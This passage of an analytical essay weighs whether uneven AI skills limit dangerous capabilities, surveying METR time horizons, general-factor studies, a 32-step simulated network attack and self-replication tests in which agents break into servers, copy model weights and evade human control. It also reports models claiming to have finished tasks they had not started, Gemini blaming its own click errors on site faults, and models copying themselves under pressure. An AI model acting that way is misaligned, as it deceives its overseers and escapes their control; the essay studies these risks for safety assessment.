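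Jones adds that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. His example is a person misusing an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology lab. This counts against the sceptic, because an attacker with one excellent skill may need fewer skills than the defenders, who have to protect every link. The argument is much stronger for keystones that consist largely of breaking into things than for one that consists of building something, such as a better AI.

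### The dispute over multiplying stages

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump's campaign had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the forecast as his main example of what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy".

Yudkowsky's complaint is about how people estimate the probabilities, not about multiplying them. People find it hard to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones went well. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so the fifth should get better odds than it did at the start. If the six chances were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the product would be 14% rather than 2%. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability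 near 1, so adding stages almost automatically lowers the answer. The list also usually leaves out other ways of reaching the same end.

A sceptic who gives each of five component skills a 50% chance of being good enough gets about 3% for the keystone capability by treating the skills as independent. But an AI system that already plans and hacks at the required level is probably strong in general, which should raise the estimate for the other three.

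In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala argued that people often discuss one detailed story of AI catastrophe and feel reassured when they find a flaw in it, although many other routes lead to the same outcome. For instance, an AI might escape confinement, but its owners might also release it to make money or because competitors had released theirs. It might gain a dangerous advantage through cyberattacks, biological weapons or social manipulation. He also pointed out that an AI could cause a catastrophe without having enough power to take over the world, which lowers the capability required on every route.

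Sotala is right that finding a flaw in one scenario is weak evidence of safety. How much his alternative routes add to the risk depends on what they share. If every route needs the same coordination across tasks, poor coordination blocks them all, as in the example of the two routes with a common weak skill. Release by the system's owners looks like a real exception, because the owners do something the system would otherwise have to do itself, though the system doesn't control this route.

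People who still make stage-by-stage estimates have answers to Yudkowsky. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to reach about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated each one assuming the earlier premises were true, as Yudkowsky asks, though nobody can check that he adjusted the numbers enough. Writing out the stages also lets critics say which number they think is wrong. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

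People's errors with long chains can also make the answer too large. In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, rather than take a simple 50% bet. But they preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. So people overrate chains in which everything must go right and underrate collections of alternatives. This supports Sotala's point about alternative routes and the sceptic's point about conjunctions.

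Multiplying probabilities can also support the opposite conclusion. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If safety has a long list of requirements, each with a modest probability, multiplying them makes disaster look almost certain. Anyone who distrusts that calculation has some reason to distrust the sceptic's, at least until the probabilities are based on measurements.

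### Time horizons and the half-life of an AI agent

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how AI success falls as tasks get longer. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

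In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation. He suggested that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, then its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

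The 80% horizon is then ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord took the rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. This is close to premise 3, but about subtasks instead of skills.

The prediction works moderately well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. It works badly for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

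The 289-minute estimate is very uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives METR's 95% interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on the post noticed that the model had solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The commenter also suspected that failures on a few tasks shorter than a minute had lowered the 80% time horizon. Neither pattern seems to fit a constant risk of failure per minute.

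Zhao refitted the METR data with different weights and exclusions. For the type of curve METR uses, the slope alone determines the ratio between the two horizons, and Zhao's slopes give the ratios in the last four rows below.

| Model and tasks | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one |
|---|---|
| Constant-hazard prediction | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original tasks, METR's figures | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks, METR's figures | 0.09 |
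| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks, Zhao's fit | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer tasks, Zhao's fit | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, newer tasks, Zhao's fit | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer tasks, Zhao's fit | 0.10 |

The two figures for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks differ by a factor of nearly three, so any exact estimate of its shortfall is unreliable. The direction of the shortfall is more consistent. The ratio is below 0.32 in all fifteen of Zhao's fits for leading models, which means that high reliability comes at much shorter task lengths than the half-life model predicts.

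Ord changed his mind in February 2026, when he accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds. Hamilton used a curve with an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the hazard is constant and lower if it falls. The values of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 becomes 44 minutes, much nearer to 27, though Ord remained puzzled by the model's results.

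A falling hazard would count against premise 3, since an agent that got through the difficult start of a project would become less and less likely to fail. But the same curve can appear when no task has a falling hazard. If half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, the success rate is 75% at 10 minutes. Squaring it predicts 56% at 20 minutes, but the actual rate is 62%, because most of the early failures are on hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that METR's curves can't rule it out, however much data METR collects on single attempts.

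Repeated attempts at the same task provide extra information, and Zhao found no model for which they clearly supported a falling hazard. For five leading models on the original tasks, they suggested that the risk of failure grows faster than task length. On the newer tasks, this result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody has checked. Even where the result holds, the explanation might be that mistakes compound, or that long tasks are harder for AI than you would expect from the time people take.

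The time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs for longer ones. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change how fast they double.

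OpenAI's figures for its own research work allow a rough check, outside METR's tasks, of whether agents run a steady risk of failure per minute. If they did, doubling the length of a task would square their success rate. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of assignments of two to four hours without human intervention and 35% of those lasting four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Squaring 46% would give 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, and squaring 23% would give 5%. The estimates are OpenAI's own, and the longer assignments may be of a different kind, but the figures fit a mixture of tasks the agents can do and tasks they can't better than they fit a steady risk.

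For premise 3, that mixture matters more than the shape of the curve. An agent with a constant hazard could complete any task with enough luck or retries, but an agent that always fails certain tasks needs somebody or something else to do them. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a coding horizon is a poor guide to whether an agent can carry out a plan that also needs negotiation.

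METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds longer tasks and ones that call for more judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on some capabilities still looks exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. More attempts at the same success rate would not have produced a useful one, and a plan that depended on that step would have stopped there.

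### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10. Because this test is end-to-end, meaning that the model attempts the whole task in one run, we can use the overall result to infer something about the parts.

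If the steps are equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate over 32 steps implies a success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, on each step. A 60% success rate over the whole attack implies about 98.4% per step, and 90% implies about 99.7%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the attack's success rate from 30% to 60%, and someone who tested only single steps might not notice it. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar effect for ordinary jobs. When AI performs several consecutive steps, small gains in its quality can bring disproportionate gains in productivity.

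However, each result comes from only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that chance could explain the whole difference. Both results also predate Mythos 5.2.

The assumption that the steps are equally hard and independent is doubtful even if the success rates are right. Some steps in an attack are routine and others are hard, and several may draw on the same knowledge, so a model that can do one can probably do the others. Information from an early step can also make later ones easier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a model could keep retrying a step without anyone shutting it out. The 96.3% would then be the success rate after any number of tries, and the rate on a network with defenders could be much lower.

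The attack would also succeed 3 times in 10 if thirty-one steps never failed and one worked 30% of the time. More practice on the thirty-one would then not help, but fixing the hard step, or having a person do it for the model, would make the attack succeed every time. Records of where the failed attempts stopped would help to distinguish the two cases, because failures spread over many steps suggest that the model is generally unreliable, while failures concentrated at one step suggest that it is weak at that step.

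## Whether AI skills rise together or separately

Premise 2 of the objection is that a system with uneven capabilities will probably lack a skill that a keystone needs. This is less likely if skills are closely correlated, because a model with some of the skills a keystone needs is then more likely to have the rest.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a single "general intelligence". Researchers now apply his approach to AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of mental tests. They usually find a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

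### How researchers extract a general factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In each column, the researcher subtracts the average from every score and divides by the standard deviation, which puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means scores on one benchmark perfectly predict scores on the other, and 0 means they don't help predict them at all.

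Principal component analysis, the most common method, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. If all its weights are positive, a model gets a high value by doing well across the board, and researchers treat the component as the general factor. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the total variance is

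share = r + (1 − r)/K

With five benchmarks and an r of 0.71, for example, the share is 77%. With no correlation at all it would still be 20%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks. Some studies instead use factor analysis, which excludes the part of each score that isn't shared with the other benchmarks and usually gives a lower figure.

### Size and release date

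The general factor in AI models looks stronger than the one in people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

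Their tests covered a narrower range than a human intelligence test does, which may have inflated the general factor. Most were about knowledge, reading or mathematics, and none involved spatial ability. The lowest correlation between any two tests, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, so a low correlation doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure different skills.

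More recent benchmarks show a similar pattern. The research institute Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate skills, you'd expect a much bigger drop.

But all these studies compare large models with small ones, or new models with old ones, or both. Skills can correlate across such a range without depending on one another. In a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older pupils have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart would rank in the same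 order on almost any benchmark.

The amount of training explains a lot. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families (sets of models that a developer builds in much the same way at different sizes). One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in their benchmark scores, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. These were base models, which had not received the specialized training that developers now add afterwards, so the result mostly describes what happens when a developer does more of the same general training.

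Two researchers have tried to remove these influences, and a good deal of correlation remained in both cases. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and subtracting each benchmark's trend over time reduced this to 77%. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) compared 19 reasoning tasks on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for each model's number of parameters, the values set during training.

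Even the remaining correlation needn't come from a single ability. Parameter count only roughly measures how much training a model received, and a developer with better data or more money could easily raise all of a model's scores at once.

The number of factors also depends on the researcher's choices. Using an ordinary factor model, Kearns found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the size of the language models, and built a second factor model that treats size separately. It also assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. This model produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and a third with 14%. A version that kept the S-shaped curve but did not treat size separately gave almost the same split, so the curve, rather than the treatment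 of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), also found three factors.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers specialize, which would support the objection. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for those released in the next six months and 64% for later ones. But the last figure comes from only four models. A table of random numbers with four rows and four columns gives a first component of around 60% on average, so the 64% is not evidence of a weaker general factor, or of any general factor.

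Krakauer also found that most correlations turned negative once he removed the general factor, which he took as a sign of specialization. Much of this pattern is a by-product of the arithmetic. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, what remains of each model's five scores after removing it must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53), so there may be smaller clusters of skills beneath the general factor.

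### Correlated skills can still be uneven

A strong general factor doesn't show that any one model's skills are level. Here are invented scores for three generations of a model:

| Generation | Programming | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 25 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, so a single factor accounts for all the variance. Yet the third model is far better at programming than at persuasion, and the gap has grown from 25 points to 65. The analysis can't detect this because the researcher first subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, which makes the two columns identical.

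Suppose a keystone requires a score of 50 in both skills. The second generation is good enough at programming, but if persuasion keeps improving by ten points a generation, it won't reach 50 until the sixth. So skills can rise together perfectly and still reach the levels a keystone requires at very different times. A general factor gives some reason to expect that later systems will have a missing skill, but premise 2 is about what a system lacks at a given moment, and to know that we need to measure skill levels.

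The two sides of this debate also use "general" differently. Ilić and Gignac point out that psychologists mean the correlation between tests, so they find general intelligence at every level of ability, whereas most computer scientists mean a particular level, usually the human one. A 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Krakauer discusses, uses the second meaning. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency, and it takes its list of abilities from a theory of human intelligence. A set of models could have a very strong general factor even if every model fell short of that definition.

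Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, which measures unevenness using levels of performance. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation among people. They cap extreme results, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of the resulting scores across tasks. It is 0 if the model is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task.

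Their worked example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and the index fell to 0.91. The example is meant to illustrate the method, not to report a finding about the models. The fall was partly inevitable, because the competition's maximum score of 15 is only 2.50 standard deviations above the average and Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve in mathematics. Any index built on tests with a maximum score will tend to fall as models approach that maximum, even if their real abilities are becoming more uneven.

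A single study can show both a general factor and an uneven profile. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests psychologists use to assess people's reasoning, working memory and flexibility. The top models matched or beat a small group of human volunteers on the text versions of all three. Models generally scored lower when the same kinds of problem came as images. People did not show this weakness, and they found the reasoning test harder in text. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, though the much lower scores on visual problems in July 2026 suggest it had not closed by then.

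### One ability or many kinds of training

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce the same correlations between benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

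A general factor also appears if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered this explanation for Spearman's results in 1916. For example, programming and AI research might go together because both involve reading code, without either depending on a single "intelligence".

Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. In the data behind its index of AI capabilities, which combines 39 benchmarks, the first component accounted for about half the variance. A much weaker second component was higher for models that were good at working as agents (carrying out tasks through a series of actions) but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated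 on coding by agents, which apparently wasn't enough on its own to make its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and the models in those two groups date from 2024 and 2025.

For keystones, the benchmarks in that second component matter more than its size. They include simulated office work, operating a desktop computer and running a factory in a video game, which are closer to replication or earning money than a science quiz is. None of them is among the twelve benchmarks that carry most of the weight in the general factor, possibly because developers tested fewer models on them and Epoch AI had to estimate the missing scores. Still, the evidence for a general factor is stronger for exam-like tests than for the work a keystone involves. None of these studies includes a benchmark for persuasion, which researchers usually test in separate trials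 with people.

Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual skill that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come fairly close to this. Scores on them correlated with standard benchmarks, which slightly favours the deep world. But only ten models were tested, and nobody outside the companies knows what was in their training data. Epoch AI also notes a selection effect, since benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention than those that confirm expectations.

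Self-improvement would work very differently in these two worlds. In the deep world, an AI system that found a way to improve the one ability would get better at everything, including whatever it was worst at. In the contingent world, it would have to train each missing skill separately, which takes suitable data and a way to check the results. Developers can afford to do this for skills that customers want. A system acting without its developer would have to find the data and computing power itself, and might have no one to check whether the training had worked.

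Toner's case that unevenness will last fits the contingent world. Her main reason is that developers can train a model hard on tasks with checkable answers, which implies that weaknesses should cluster in skills where feedback is slow, expensive or a matter of opinion. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest that this kind of training may make models more uneven, though they haven't tested it. Toner adds that even work people can do by video call may depend on experience that a model hasn't had. Her husband, a chemist, used to get advice from a senior scientist with decades of laboratory experience. The scientist could in principle have given it remotely, but Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI system advising him as well without ever having tinkered with equipment.

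The argument that AI skills will even out starts from the history of language models. General training in predicting the next word of ordinary web text was enough for them to overtake specialized systems at one language task after another. More of this training may fill the remaining gaps. Toner mentions a well-known chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that puts all of AI on a single line, from preschooler through smart high-school student to automated AI researcher. She considers it the clearest example of the view she doubts.

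Levelling doesn't require the deep world. If developers can keep adding new kinds of tasks to training, a model may become competent at nearly everything people have thought to include. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this approach, but expects every improvement to cost money if skills don't carry over from one task to another. The evidence here supports something in between, with general training improving most skills and targeted training then improving some of them much further.

 

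On that reading, premise 2 is weakest for a keystone capability that combines skills whose results a computer can check, such as programming and finding software flaws. It is stronger for one that also needs research taste or long-term business judgment.

### Whether a model combines the skills it has

The brain-injured cooks knew how to make each dish but couldn't get them all ready at the same time. An AI model with every component skill might likewise be unable to coordinate them. If so, even being equally good at all of them wouldn't be enough to give it the capability said to unlock all others.

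Some evidence suggests that models get better at combining skills as they get better at the skills themselves. Ruan and colleagues used scores on simple benchmarks to predict how well models would do as agents on multi-step tasks. They fitted the relationship on models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted the results of the much stronger GPT-4. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. If combining skills were a separate ability that varied independently, these predictions should have been less accurate. But agent tasks in 2024 were short by today's standards, and a model's performance can be predictable even if it combines its skills poorly.

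The working memory test in Haznitrama and colleagues' study shows a more specific failure. Tokens are hidden in a grid of boxes, and the player has to find them without reopening boxes that can't contain one. The models could see a full history of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember anything. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it received the grid only as an image, and 0.989 when it also received a text description that added no new information. GPT-5 could evidently follow the state of the game, and it could get at least some of the information from the images, but it did much worse when it had to do both.

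Misreading the images might explain all of this, so the researchers separated two kinds of error. Choosing a box that doesn't exist suggests that a model has misread the image, while reopening an empty box suggests that it has lost track of the game. The weaker models made more errors of the first kind, and the stronger models' errors were mostly of the second. The text description was a form of environmental support that took little effort to provide, so a failure to combine two skills may be easy for someone else to fix.

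A card-sorting test produced another failure of this sort. The player must work out an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changes. On the image version, most of the weaker models' errors came after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one that feedback had shown to be wrong. A test of rule discovery alone would not have detected these errors.

Longer trials in realistic settings require models to combine more skills. Toner describes AI Village, a project that gives several models their own computers and a goal. In one round they competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini set up a shop, sold a few items and wrote a blog post reporting technical faults, such as a publish button that didn't respond. All but one of these faults were actually Gemini's own failures to click in the right place.

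In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It chose products, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. But it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, gave customers a payment address it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. Each mistake involved a task that a language model can easily do when asked directly, such as comparing two prices, but Claude didn't do it when running the shop required it.

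Both trials took place in 2025 or earlier, with models that several newer generations have since replaced. Each is a single case that Toner picked because it was striking. The shop did open and the merchandise did sell, so it is possible for a model to combine the skills involved. We don't know how often a model would succeed, because nobody has counted the comparable attempts that failed. The same applies to accidents and attacks involving AI systems, which mostly become public when they have gone far enough for somebody to notice.

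Measuring a success rate requires many runs of the same whole task, with a record of where each one failed. The UK AI Security Institute reports the number of attempts at its simulated 32-step attack, but all the steps are part of breaking into computer networks. The results are therefore much better evidence about combining different cyber skills than about combining cyber skill with persuasion or the judgment to run a business.

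## Replication: copying itself and staying in operation

Several teams have tested replication from start to finish, which provides better evidence than separate scores for cyber skill or planning. Researchers reported by 2025 that AI models could copy themselves, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, describes replication onto outside infrastructure as still out of reach. These findings seem to conflict partly because "replication" can mean copying files, starting a working copy, or keeping a growing population of copies running without its operators.

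### What each kind of replication requires

A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in a very large file. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model can't normally read its own weights. But if it works as an agent on the computer that holds them, it can copy the file like any other. Copying a file takes very little skill, but getting access to the weights is difficult because the developers of commercial models guard them.

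Starting a working copy also takes system administration, the ability to notice one's own mistakes, and either cyber skill or money. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying "a complete, functional replica" on other machines without human supervision, including the model's weights and the software around it. The system must pay for or break into a computer with enough memory, install the software, start the model and notice if the copy doesn't respond.

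To keep a population running, the copies must also find new machines faster than they lose old ones. Computers crash, bills fall due, and people who discover an unwanted AI on their servers will try to remove it. The copies therefore need to plan over weeks or months and adapt to opponents. People who worry about replication usually mean this sustained kind, since a single extra copy on a known server is easy to switch off.

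*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) describes a similar ability, "autonomous replication and adaptation", as a cluster of capabilities, including acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new obstacles. Its four simple agents completed only the easiest of 12 relevant tasks. The people who first measured replication thus assumed premise 1 of the objection, that a keystone needs several component skills.

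### RepliBench and the logic of testing parts

The AI Security Institute published RepliBench in April 2025. Its fault tree divides replication into four necessary branches: obtaining the model's weights, copying the model onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control. The branches contain 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all. Models attempted the tasks in closed test environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

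The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on the hardest variants. The scoring was generous because a model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will pass about half the time. This scoring helps detect a dangerous ability early, but the scores greatly understate how often an agent would fail if it had to do many of these tasks in a row.

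The seven models tested were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting a suitable computer on a provider's website. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They were much worse at getting model weights past realistic security and at setting up copies that would keep running. They failed completely at a simple identity check, which required a convincing document for an invented person. The Institute expected newer image generators to improve that result substantially, so the models' tools may have been a bigger obstacle there than their planning or judgment.

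The Institute concluded only that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own. A model that can do them all still might not be able to replicate, because RepliBench never requires it to join the tasks together, which the brain-injured cooks found hard.

A model that fails one task may still be able to replicate by another route, unless the fault tree includes every alternative. For example, an identity check blocks an AI from opening an ordinary bank account, but not from breaking into somebody else's server. Some models also claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. A low score could therefore reflect unwillingness, which might change with a different instruction.

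Scores have risen a great deal since. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the Institute's December 2025 report that measured self-replication capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The Institute also reported that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations. The survey that called outside replication out of reach relied on RepliBench results from April 2025, more than a year earlier.

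### Tests of the whole task

The best-known early experiments came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In one, models created a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), succeeded in 70% of trials when it had direct access to the target computer. These experiments tested whether a model could start a working copy, but not whether it could obtain a computer to run it on.

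Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research added a break-in to the test. They told an agent on one computer to break into a second and install a complete copy of a model and its software there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request.

On the first target, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs. In later rounds, its copies attacked new targets and succeeded 9% and 6% of the time. The smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 33% on the first target, using a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Among the leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and GPT-5.4 reached 33%. These rates exclude runs where the model refused. Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring ability, but GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs.

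The records of where runs stopped are more informative than the final rates:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the model server | Got an answer from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
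| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Claude Opus 4 broke in every time but almost never finished. A test of its cyber skill alone would have scored it at 100% and would not have shown that it usually couldn't move the weights. Opus 4.5 could usually move the weights, but it rarely got the installed copy to respond. Opus 4.6 had little trouble with any stage. These results illustrate the weakest-link problem and show how fast a weak link can disappear, since Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

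The larger Qwen model lost more runs at the handover than at any other step, when the agent that had broken in passed the work to a second agent that was supposed to do the copying. Of the 30 runs that gained full control, only 12 went on to find the model's files. Palisade attributes most failures after the handover to transfers timing out or the model running out of context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. If that's right, better software around the model could prevent many of these failures without making the model more capable.

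Palisade's setup also made the task easier. Each target had one easy security flaw and no defences, and it stored login details where a real website rarely would. The agent knew the target's name, and the target already had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead. Opus 4.6's 81% is therefore its success rate at installing Qwen, which did much worse than Opus 4.6 on the same test.

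In a separate demonstration, Palisade's researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers had prepared all the targets, and they stopped the chain after three copies. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but a single run isn't enough to estimate how often one would succeed.

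Critics focused on conditions outside the laboratory. Watkins, one of the experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said replicating a full language model is nothing like spreading a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to do it. The experts also thought moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. Palisade agrees that few servers on the internet have suitable hardware, but expects that to change as capable models get smaller.

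Whether a model was instructed to replicate also matters, because a system can be able to do something without being inclined to do it. Air and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which over half of the tested models, given access to a cluster of computers, tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. That is more troubling than obeying a direct order. Still, starting extra copies on computers the operator has provided is a normal way to handle a heavy workload, and it requires far less than staying in operation elsewhere.

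### How unreliable copies can still multiply

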